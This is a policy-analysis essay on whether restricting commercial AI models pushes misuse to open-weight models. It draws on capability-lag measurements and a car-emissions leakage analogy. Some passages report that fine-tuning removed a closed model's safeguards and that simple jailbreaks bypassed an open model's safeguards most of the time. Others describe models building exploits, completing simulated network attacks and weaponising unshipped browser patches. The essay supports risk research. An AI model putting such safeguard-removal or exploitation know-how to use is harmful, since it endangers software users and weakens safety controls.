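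1. Most countries cannot train advanced models. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. For many others, open-weight models are one of the few ways to have AI under their own control.
2. When a government restricts access to these models, people still want what the models do.
3. They turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules.
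4. Oversight is weaker there, so the authorities lose sight of what people are doing without a matching fall in risk.
5. Restricting downloads also leaves a deeper weakness in place. Researchers stripped the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it through the company's own API, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents.

Gomes concludes that governments should make openness safer instead of restricting it, mainly through chips that can prove what they are running. Gomes says only that restrictions "may" displace risk, and that the danger arises when people have no "governed alternatives", such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service.

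The argument is about limits on access to open weights, whereas a rule on commercial APIs leaves open weights available, and displaced users would switch to them. The point about oversight applies even more strongly to API restrictions, because someone who leaves an API for a downloaded model may not be visible to anyone, while someone who loses access to open weights and turns to a foreign cloud service is visible to that service's owner.

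The claim that people go elsewhere carries over less well, because the evidence for it doesn't show what share of them do. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. That figure doesn't include the chips that export controls kept from reaching their buyers. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools against their organisation's rules. A single employee would be enough for an organisation to be counted in that 69%.

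Both examples also involve people with a strong and lasting need. Buyers of smuggled chips wanted them enough to risk prosecution, and office workers wanted help with daily tasks. A person who asks a chatbot for something harmful on a whim has no comparable need. The public tools that employees use against the rules are also typically hosted services such as ChatGPT, so the survey is better evidence that people choose commercial services for convenience than that they switch to open models after a refusal.

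A narrow safeguard also doesn't meet Gomes's condition that people have no governed alternative, because a filter that blocks requests for malware leaves the rest of the service available. A rule that shut out whole groups of people would come closer to meeting it, but even that does not always send people to open models. Access to Claude is blocked in Iran, yet Anthropic found three accounts whose users worked for Iranian state propaganda bodies and had got in with foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location.

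Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, which is a reason to expect less displacement than Gomes does. Skill is becoming less of a barrier as more people publish models with the safeguards already removed, but the point about incentive still holds. The two positions also overlap, because Bengio and colleagues worry about highly motivated attackers, and Gomes accepts that people who specifically want to avoid oversight will leave even when they have a monitored alternative. Those people are the hardest to stop with a rule against misuse. Gomes's argument gives good reason to think they will become harder to see, but little reason to think that most other blocked users will follow them.

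### What providers can no longer see

When a misuser switches to a downloaded open model, the provider can no longer log their requests, ban their account or report them. Casper and colleagues say that researchers also find it hard to track how far open models spread and what people do with them. Governments therefore have less evidence about whether misuse is growing.

A provider can also warn others. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its platform, and Anthropic found and removed an account on Claude that was producing Kenyan political posts in batches of 50. Nobody could have given such a warning if the operator had been running a model on their own computer. In the Takaichi case, the user came back to have a report edited, which is the only reason OpenAI learned that the campaign against her had gone ahead.

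Losing these controls can make a displaced user more harmful even if the open model is less capable. Suppose a fraudster on a commercial API does one unit of harm a month, and at the end of each month the provider has a 20% chance of catching the fraudster and ending the fraud for good. Over a year, the fraudster does about 4.7 units of harm on average. With an open model, the fraudster does only 0.6 units a month, but nobody intervenes, so the yearly total is 7.2. In the accounting model, *r* is about 1.5.

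The result depends on whether bans work. If the fraudster can replace a banned account within a day, the API allows almost 12 units of harm a year, and *r* falls to about 0.6. The provider then loses mostly information when the fraudster leaves. That information still has some value because companies use it to improve their filters and warn victims.

Victims of displaced users can still report a fraud or find an intruder in a network, and a company that hosts an open model can keep records if it chooses. But investigators who lack a provider's logs may have to rely on luck, such as an attacker's carelessness. Unit 42 found the Zhuhai hacker because the AI agent had accidentally put the hacker's whole working directory on the internet. Dream discovered the Taiwan operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files.

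### The missing displacement rate

None of these reports and papers gives a displacement rate for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the accounts they ban, but they seldom learn what the users do next. Counting bans does not help much. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but one person can hold many accounts, and a banned user may open a new account, switch to another model or do neither.

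The companies' reports are also a skewed sample. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source ones to avoid being watched. The reports miss people who have left completely, which makes displacement look too low, and people who gave up after a refusal, which makes it look too high. Nobody knows which group is larger or would have done more harm.

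Bengio and colleagues write that systematic data remain limited on how common and how severe AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are. Without such data, researchers cannot tell whether harm fell after a new safeguard or the same harm came from another source.

A provider could get part of the answer by introducing a stricter filter for some accounts before others and comparing how many users in each group reword their requests, return under another name or stop asking. To find out where those who stopped asking went, researchers would need evidence from outside the provider, such as records from companies that host open models, computers seized by police or interviews with offenders.

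## What a delay is worth when open models catch up within months

Restricting the strongest closed models prevents some harms until an open model can do the same job. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Supporters of restrictions argue that even a few months are valuable because defenders can use them to fix what attackers will soon be able to exploit.

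On this argument, harmful abilities will eventually reach everyone, as critics say, but they will do less damage if people have prepared. Restricting commercial models gives defenders a head start, and the time open models take to catch up determines how long it lasts. If a company sold its best model without safeguards, attackers would get it on the same day as defenders.

### The adaptation buffer

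In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner named this period the "adaptation buffer". Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, and that society should also work on adapting to it.

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. Toner shares their worry but thinks the plan would fail, because the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. A government can track the few most expensive AI systems in the world, but not every system that passes a fixed threshold, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, because a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming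 chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

The argument for the buffer has three premises: the lag is real, defenders get access or a clear warning first, and they use the time. In Toner's version, the buffer can start before any model has a dangerous ability, as soon as tests show that the ability is coming. Delaying open releases or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier can therefore lengthen it. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used security software, and planning how to recover from a major attack.

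Toner does not claim that this will be enough, and is not optimistic about society's chances if several dangers arrive within a few years. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. Something milder happened in late 2024, when the best agent frameworks raised success on a software engineering test by almost 40%, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models.

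### How AISI measured the lag

In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. AISI tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well. The lag is the time between the release of the closed model and the release of the open model that matched it.

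The first test had 70 narrow tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code or breaking into a website. AISI rated 18 as suitable for technical people with little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched two models that were four months older, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

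The second test used simulated networks called cyber ranges. In the main one, "The Last Ones", a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

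AISI estimated that open models lag by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had suggested a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI considers the cyber ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them. It is also unclear whether a model that gets stuck on a range lacks hacking skill or cannot keep a long plan going. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests and so probably underestimated them slightly. The results apply only to hacking and do not predict how quickly open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability jumped in April 2026.

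### Whether the lag survived the April jump

Several groups have measured the lag since then. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examined the same open model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports NIST's estimate for the model's successor, GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, gives a separate estimate for GLM-5.3. The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026).

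| Open model | Estimate | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, all abilities tested | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | NIST, reported by AsiaOne | Leading US systems | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry, hacking | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
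| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | AISI, new cyber ranges | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months to release, 5 to the weights |

The lag depends on the test, and the two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by two or three months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at writing exploits, the programs attackers use to take advantage of vulnerabilities.

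The ability to build exploits is one example of the lag. Mythos Preview had it in April. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code on the target, and the leading US models built these for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 built none.

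Kimi K3 did better in "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given initial access. They call the results preliminary because they ran only a few tests. They also switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so they compared what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

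By early September, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a report for Anthropic, found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The open model therefore lagged by about five months in this ability. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against the safeguarded Claude models.

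Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but separate tests by the security firm Irregular also found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model so far, though still well behind closed models. It refused none of the 13 multi-stage attacks and completed three at least once, AsiaOne reported. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

### What three months are worth

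Suppose, for illustration, that attackers could use a new ability to exploit 100 weaknesses, and that defenders repair 10% of the remaining weaknesses each month. After five months, which is within AISI's newer range for the lag, 59 are left. After eight months, which is within its range for 2025, 43 are left. Shortening the lag from eight months to five would therefore give attackers 16 more weaknesses to exploit when they get the ability.

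Defenders would also keep making repairs after an open model caught up, so total exposure depends on both how many weaknesses remain that day and how long they stay open. One way to measure it is to add up the weaknesses still open in each later month. With no lag, the total is 1,000 "weakness-months". It falls to about 590 with a five-month lag and 430 with an eight-month lag. The delay therefore reduces total exposure, even if defenders would have made all the same repairs without it.

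The benefit depends on how fast they work:

| Repaired each month | Left after 5 months | Left after 8 months | Extra weaknesses with the shorter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2% | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| 10% | 59 | 43 | 16 |
| 30% | 17 | 6 | 11 |

If nobody repairs anything, the delay only postpones the attacks, because attackers still find all 100 weaknesses when the open model arrives. The length of the delay also matters less if repair is very fast, since few weaknesses remain after five months.

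The calculation leaves out new weaknesses. If programmers add five a month and defenders repair 10%, about 80 are left after five months and 72 after eight. The three extra months are then worth half as much as they were without new weaknesses.

### Ten thousand vulnerabilities and "Black October"

Defenders got access to Mythos Preview first because Anthropic initially limited it to trusted organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. Fasano and colleagues write that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had a similar model. This is the best evidence that defenders use the delay, but the figure is for vulnerabilities found, not repaired. Attackers can still exploit a vulnerability until someone has written a fix and users have installed it.

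The period after the window closed is harder to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, responded to Anthropic's warning on 6 October. Blanco reported that Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no such attacks happened. It could also mean that defenders used the window well.

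In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that became known as "Black October." Lambert's best guess was that patching of the internet had sped up, and he took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. He also mentioned a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but thought the industry was a poor indicator of new harm because it has such a long history of hacks.

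A wave of disclosures would occur if defenders were finding weaknesses faster, but also if attackers were finding them, so counting disclosures is not enough to distinguish the two cases. The disclosures do show that a great deal of repair work remained in October, after GLM-5.3's weights were public.

### A lag that may keep shrinking

If open models matched closed ones on the day of release, there would be no window. The lag's fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 was a step in that direction, and distillation may be one of the causes. But the lag has not fallen steadily. In December AISI judged that it had "broadly held", even though open models had to match the April jump to keep up. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures, though neither model completed the hardest one.

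A steady lag also keeps defenders ahead if they have access to the latest closed models. When an open model matches the closed models of June, these defenders can still use the closed models of November to look for weaknesses it would miss. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases, but considers it only one part of preparing. It doesn't help organisations that lack access to the stronger model or have access but haven't used it.

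Developers of open models can lengthen the delay themselves. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks of extra safety testing and first gave it to selected security partners in controlled environments. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but did not publish its weights until November, and until then it could still monitor and block users. These delays were short and voluntary, so defenders cannot count on them.

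### Cheap models and repeated attempts

Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, AISI's runs cost:

| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

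Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) likewise put GLM-5.2's running costs at roughly half those of leading US models. The cost of running a downloaded copy can differ because it depends on the hardware. AISI ran the open models through other providers.

Low prices matter because they let an attacker try repeatedly. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts raise that to 90%. Retrying works less well in a network with active defenders, where the first few failures may set off an alarm.

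Once an open model has an ability, a low price lets more people use it, and more often, which makes repairs before that point more valuable. Defenders can also afford to check more of their own software, although they still have to fix what they find. The low price does not make open models catch up sooner, and repeated attempts may not help with a task that is beyond the model.

### Institutions that cannot patch in months

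Many organisations take a long time to start repairs. Suppose the defenders in the earlier example need three months to get budgets approved and staff in place before they begin repairing 10% a month. An eight-month lag then leaves 59 weaknesses and a five-month lag leaves 81, a difference of 22, compared with 16 if repairs start immediately. A lag of three months or less would not help them.

Even fast software makers take time to deliver a fix after writing it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Such an exploit needs only one click from the victim.

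Attackers can learn what to exploit from each published fix, which seriously weakens the idea that defenders can catch up after an open release. It is also a reason to fix flaws during the lag, before a capable open model exists. Attackers can't use the model to exploit a flaw that users have already patched, but if the fix is published a few months later, they can try to exploit the flaw before users install it.

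Slow institutions also benefit from other people's repairs. When the maker of a browser or operating system fixes a weakness, everyone whose software updates automatically is protected. Suppose half of the 100 weaknesses are in such software, where defenders repair 20% a month, and half are in equipment such as hospital devices and factory controllers, where they repair 2%. After eight months 51 weaknesses are left, about five-sixths of them in the equipment. A few more months would remove few of those. Owners of this equipment would do better to use the time to disconnect what they can, make backups and practise recovering from an attack.

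### Biological harms have no quick patch

The argument for delay is weaker for biological weapons. A company can fix a program in days, but a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks can take years. If a countermeasure takes three years and open models catch up in six months, two and a half years of work remain when the open model arrives.

The lag in biology is also less well measured. AISI's trends report used outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. In the CAISI tests, GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 92.9% for Mythos Preview. On a harder science test, it scored 74.5% to Mythos Preview's 83%. These results give little reason to expect a long lag in scientific knowledge, though neither test measures whether a model could help someone make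 a weapon. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models did.

Some of the delay has probably already passed. AISI first saw models write workable laboratory protocols in late 2024. If open models lag as much in biology as they do in general, they would have matched those models during 2025. AISI also found that non-experts using the leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Toner thought society had already entered the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens.

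Toner proposes measures that do not depend on a patch. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests, and governments can stockpile protective equipment. Both measures could make progress within months if the organisations and suppliers already exist. Broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and a universal flu vaccine would take much longer, so work on them has to begin when tests first suggest that a dangerous ability is coming, well before a closed model has it.

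Postponing a catastrophe also has some value even if nobody uses the extra time to prepare. If misuse of open models with a certain ability carried a 3% chance of catastrophe each year, a six-month delay would avoid about 1.5 percentage points of risk. That may be worthwhile when millions of lives are at stake, but the 3% annual risk would still begin when the delay ended.

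## State emission rules whose gains leaked to other states

A restriction can also fail even if no user switches to another route. If one limit applies to the covered and uncovered routes together, a reduction on the covered routes leaves room for an increase on the uncovered ones. Economists predicted this when 14 US states planned limits on greenhouse gases from new cars while a national standard also applied. In their simulation, increased emissions elsewhere offset 70–80% of the reduction from new cars in those states.

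The state rules were called the "Pavley limits" after Fran Pavley, the California assemblywoman who sponsored the original bill. They required carmakers to cut emissions per mile by about 30% by 2016 and 45% by 2020. The national standard, corporate average fuel economy (CAFE), set a minimum average fuel economy for the cars each maker sold in the country, and another for its light trucks. Burning a gallon of petrol releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so both rules in effect limited how much petrol new vehicles burned per mile.

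### How a national average can cancel a state's gains

Suppose a national standard limits a carmaker's new cars to an average of 300 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, and the carmaker just meets it. States with half of its sales then impose a limit of 270 grams. Complying lowers the carmaker's national average to 285 grams, so it can now sell cars that average 330 grams in the other states and still meet the national standard. It has a reason to do so if buyers there will pay for larger or more powerful cars than the standard had allowed it to sell.

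| Grams per mile | States with the limit | Other states | National average | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National standard only | 300 | 300 | 300 | |
| State limit added | 270 | 330 | 300 | 100% |
| State limit added, but buyers elsewhere want nothing above 320 | 270 | 320 | 295 | 67% |
| State limit added, and the national standard applies to the other states separately | 270 | 300 | 285 | None |

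Leakage is also lower if some makers already do better than the national standard, because they could already have sold more high-emission cars in other states without violating it.

The last row shows one of the remedies that Goulder and Stavins (2011) describe in *Challenges from State-Federal Interactions in US Climate Change Policy*. They say a federal carbon tax would also avoid the problem, since people in other states would pay the same tax on each ton whatever one state did. The leakage therefore comes from the shared limit, not from partial coverage alone. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem similarly conclude that some partial climate policies add to the total reduction and others raise total emissions, depending on their design, location and timing.

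### Simulating the car market

*Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009) models the American car market from 2009 to 2020. The model has 1,064 kinds of vehicle, which differ by manufacturer, age, size, region and whether they are cars or trucks. Each year, manufacturers choose prices, fuel economy and research spending to maximise profit under both the state and federal rules. Buyers choose between new and used vehicles, and owners scrap old vehicles no longer worth repairing.

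The main scenario assumes that two more states join the original 14, which brings the states with limits to 41.5% of the market. Their limit falls from 360 grams per mile in 2009 to 203 in 2020, while the national standard also tightens. A summary by Goulder and colleagues gives the results for the first year:

| | Petrol use without the state limits (million gallons) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| New cars in states with limits | 1,484 | −126.9 |
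| New cars in other states | 2,227 | +90.5 |
| Used cars | 33,526 | +10.9 |
| Total | 37,237 | −25.5 |

New cars in other states cancel 71% of the reduction and used cars another 9%, so leakage is 80%. Over the whole period to 2020, it is about 70%. The journal version, *Unintended Consequences From Nested State and Federal Regulations* (2012), puts leakage at 74% for the first phase of the limits and 65% for the second. It also finds that counting leakage roughly doubles the cost per ton of emissions avoided.

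Of the first-year increase of 90.5 million gallons in other states, 76.7 million comes from individual models with worse fuel economy than they would otherwise have, because automakers leave out fuel-saving features there that they no longer need to meet the national standard. Most of the rest comes from higher new-car sales.

Coverage makes a large difference:

| Share of the market with the limits | Petrol saved nationwide, 2009–2020 | Cost per gallon saved |
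|---|---|---|
| 11.1% (California alone) | 0.8 billion gallons | $9.67 |
| 41.5% (main scenario) | 4.0 billion gallons | $7.77 |
| 70% | 11.7 billion gallons | $4.86 |
| 100% | 27.4 billion gallons | $2.99 |

Going from 41.5% to full coverage multiplies the savings by almost seven, because carmakers have fewer places to sell cars that use more fuel. Stricter limits also reduce leakage. When Goulder and colleagues modeled a higher state requirement of 30 miles per gallon in 2009 and 50 in 2020, leakage fell to 53%, because more carmakers then beat the national standard without aiming to.

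All of these figures are predictions. In May 2009 the Obama administration agreed to tighten the national standard, and the states dropped the first phase of their limits, so nobody could observe the leakage. The predictions depend heavily on how much the national standard was constraining carmakers. Goulder and colleagues mention a study that put the cost to carmakers at only $8–18 per car for each extra mile per gallon, compared with $50–600 in their own main scenario. They therefore tried a version in which the standard cost carmakers nothing at first. Leakage was still 69% over the whole period, because the national standard's scheduled increases soon began to constrain them.

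### Why better technology hardly helped

Supporters of the state limits expected other states to benefit too, because carmakers would invest in fuel-saving technology to meet the limits and could then use it in every car they sold.

The shared standard weakens this effect. In the earlier example, suppose a new engine design cuts the emissions of cars in the other states from 330 grams to 320. The national average falls to 295, so the maker can let emissions in those states return to 330 by selling heavier or more powerful cars there.

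In the simulation, the limits lead to research that improves compact cars in all states by an extra 1.2 miles per gallon by 2020. Carmakers respond by selling more large vehicles and leaving out other fuel-saving features. The main scenario assumes that 40% of improvements come from research that carmakers can use everywhere. Raising this share to 75% reduces leakage only slightly. Leakage falls sharply once the share passes 90%, because the technology is then good enough that the national standard no longer constrains most carmakers. However, Goulder and colleagues consider a share that high implausible.

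### Old cars that stay on the road longer

The smaller part of the leakage comes from an effect the economist Howard Gruenspecht described in 1982. Stricter rules make new cars more expensive, which increases demand for used cars and raises their value. Owners then repair cars they would otherwise have scrapped. These older cars tend to burn more fuel, and keeping them on the road also slows the spread of safety standards through the fleet.

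Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) found in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* that when a used car's value rises by 1%, owners scrap about 0.7% fewer such cars. At that rate, fuel economy standards lose 13–16% of their expected fuel savings because owners keep used cars longer. Goulder and colleagues had predicted a loss of 24–39% if the whole country adopted the Pavley limits, but they had assumed that scrapping responds more strongly to prices.

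This loss would occur even if every state took part. An earlier draft, *Impacts of State-Level Limits on Greenhouse Gases per Mile*, points out that any nationwide rule covering only new cars would cause the same loss.

### When the state moves first

The simulation treats the planned national standard as fixed. Joshua Linn, an economist at the University of Maryland and the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that state rules can change it. His paper *Emissions Standards and Electric Vehicle Targets for Passenger Vehicles* (2023) studies a different state rule, which in effect requires manufacturers to sell a minimum share of plug-in vehicles. California and 14 other states, which together accounted for about a third of new vehicle sales, had adopted that rule.

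Linn also finds that the state rule does not reduce total emissions when federal standards are held fixed. Extra plug-in vehicles raise a maker's average fuel economy, so it can sell less efficient petrol cars while still meeting the federal standards. Total emissions can even rise, because the federal standards don't count the emissions from generating the electricity that plug-in vehicles use.

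Linn's objection concerns timing. California set its requirements for 2025 in 2012, years before the federal agencies settled their own standards for that year. The argument has three steps:

1. California commits makers to selling more plug-in vehicles in a future year.
2. Federal agencies take this commitment as their starting point. Since makers will have to sell those vehicles anyway, the agencies do not count the cost as part of the cost of a tighter federal standard.
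3. A tighter federal standard now has larger net benefits, so the agencies are more likely to adopt one.

To estimate the size of the effect, Linn built a model of vehicle buyers and makers from survey data on 1.5 million purchases between 2010 and 2018. Makers in the model choose prices, technology, fuel economy and horsepower. Linn assumed that officials choose the standard with the greatest net benefit to society, and did not model how they reach decisions.

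The main comparison uses two levels of the state requirement, 10% and 22%. These are percentages of credits, and a vehicle with a long electric range earns several, so the required share of vehicles is lower. Tightening federal standards from their 2016 level to their 2022 level is worth $9 billion a year with the 10% requirement and $22 billion with the 22% requirement. Linn estimates that in either case the federal change would avoid 66–69 million metric tons of carbon dioxide over the lifetimes of the vehicles sold in one year. If the stricter state requirement causes the federal change, the combined cost is $50–100 per ton, comparable to estimates of the damage a ton does.

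That "if" is the weak point. Tightening the federal standards is worth $9 billion even with the lower state requirement, so officials who chose between the two levels by net benefit alone would tighten them in both cases, and the state rule would not have affected their decision. It matters only if officials can choose levels in between, or if other considerations make the decision close. Linn acknowledges that nobody can establish definitively whether the state rule caused the federal one. Politics clearly mattered too, since the Trump administration weakened the federal standards in 2020 and the Biden administration tightened them again in 2021, long after California had set its targets.

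The 2009 agreement is better historical evidence. Goulder and Stavins criticize overlapping rules, but they write that the Pavley limits helped bring about the tighter national standard. Carmakers did not want to face two sets of rules, so they were willing to support a stricter national standard if the states gave up their own. An earlier Supreme Court ruling also pushed the federal government towards regulating greenhouse gases.

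State limits could more than make up for the leakage if they made nationwide limits even modestly more likely. In the simulation, the state limits save 4.0 billion gallons and a nationwide version saves 27.4 billion. If the state limits raised by 17 percentage points the chance that the nationwide version would replace them, the expected additional savings would equal the 4.0 billion gallons they save directly.

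### The California effect

Strict rules in one place can also spread without a bargain of this kind. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" because other jurisdictions often end up with the standards California adopts (Ma and Woods, 2022, *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S.*). Other governments may copy the rule. Carmakers may also build every car to the strictest standard because designing and producing two versions costs more. They would then have little reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere.

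By 1967 California had its own car emission standards, and several other states were preparing to follow. According to a history from the National Academies, carmakers told Congress that the way they built cars required a single national standard.

Evidence from trade supports the same conclusion. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export more cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards. This is a correlation in an industry with unusually strong reasons to standardise its products. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked beyond cars to the cost of each state's pollution controls between 1977 and 1994, and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states.

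The California effect assumes that carmakers sell identical cars in every state, whereas the Pavley simulation by Goulder and colleagues lets them give the same model better fuel economy in one group of states than in the other. This accounts for most of the first-year leakage. Selling identical cars everywhere would have prevented that leakage, but makers could still have shipped more of their large models to states without the limits, because a limit on average emissions does not require any particular car to change.

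### What carries over to AI

The main cause of leakage in the Pavley case has no direct counterpart in AI. No law caps the average or total danger of all AI models, so an open-weight developer gains no new freedom to release dangerous models when Anthropic or OpenAI tightens its filters. The 70–80% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much harm would move from commercial APIs to open models. That depends on how many blocked users switch, whereas the extra emissions in Texas would have come from Texans buying less efficient cars rather than from Californians avoiding the rule.

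A government could accidentally create the same problem by setting one limit on the combined risk from all models and letting developers use any allowance that others left unused. Stricter safeguards on APIs would then allow riskier open releases. Separate limits for APIs and open releases would prevent this, just as a separate national standard for the other states would have prevented the leakage in the car example.

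The used-car effect has a loose parallel in AI. If restrictions make a new commercial model more expensive or less useful, some people will keep using an older open model. Unlike emission rules, which increase the number of old cars, AI restrictions don't add old models, but they can increase how much people use them.

The influence of early rules on later ones is more likely to carry over to AI. Once the US government has built tests for closed models with advanced hacking abilities, running those tests on an open model takes much less work than starting from scratch. This is close to the second step of Linn's argument. The White House was reportedly preparing to extend its framework to frontier open models in August 2026, but nobody has estimated how much the existing tests affect the chance of such an extension.

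Industry pressure for a single standard may be weaker than it was with cars. Carmakers sold in both groups of states, so a single standard made their business simpler. Many AI companies depend mainly on either selling API access or releasing open-weight models. API sellers have a reason to want the same rules for their open-weight competitors, who have a reason to resist. Companies can also get uniform rules by having the stricter ones removed, as with the draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

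A strict law in one place could plausibly raise standards elsewhere, which is known as the California effect, but a strict law on APIs is less likely to raise standards for open-weight models. A developer that publishes one set of weights worldwide may find it easiest to meet the strictest law that applies to open releases. If a law applies only to APIs, the developer has no such reason to change its open release, because it can add filters to its hosted service and publish the same model without them.

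## How rules on commercial models change open ones

A rule on commercial APIs can affect open models, because open developers can copy a commercial company's precautions, train on its outputs or win its customers. Governments can also reach many users of open models through the companies that host the models and the chips that run them. The accounting model assumes that the rule doesn't affect the open models themselves. In it, blocked users may switch to open models, but developers publish the same models, at the same time and with the same precautions, as they would have without the rule.

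In the first example from the accounting model, the rule removed 60 units of harm from the API, but 24 moved to open models, raising the harm done with them from 50 units to 74. If the rule also led to open models that were 10% more harmful, it would add 7.4 units, about a fifth of the net reduction of 36. Open models would have to become about 49% more harmful to cancel that reduction. If the rule instead made them 10% less harmful, it would prevent another 7.4 units.

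### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after more safety tests. The company was worried about the model's hacking ability, which "developed faster than we expected" during training, according to its model card. It planned to have selected security partners test the model in controlled settings first, then give more people access, including through the API, and release the weights last.

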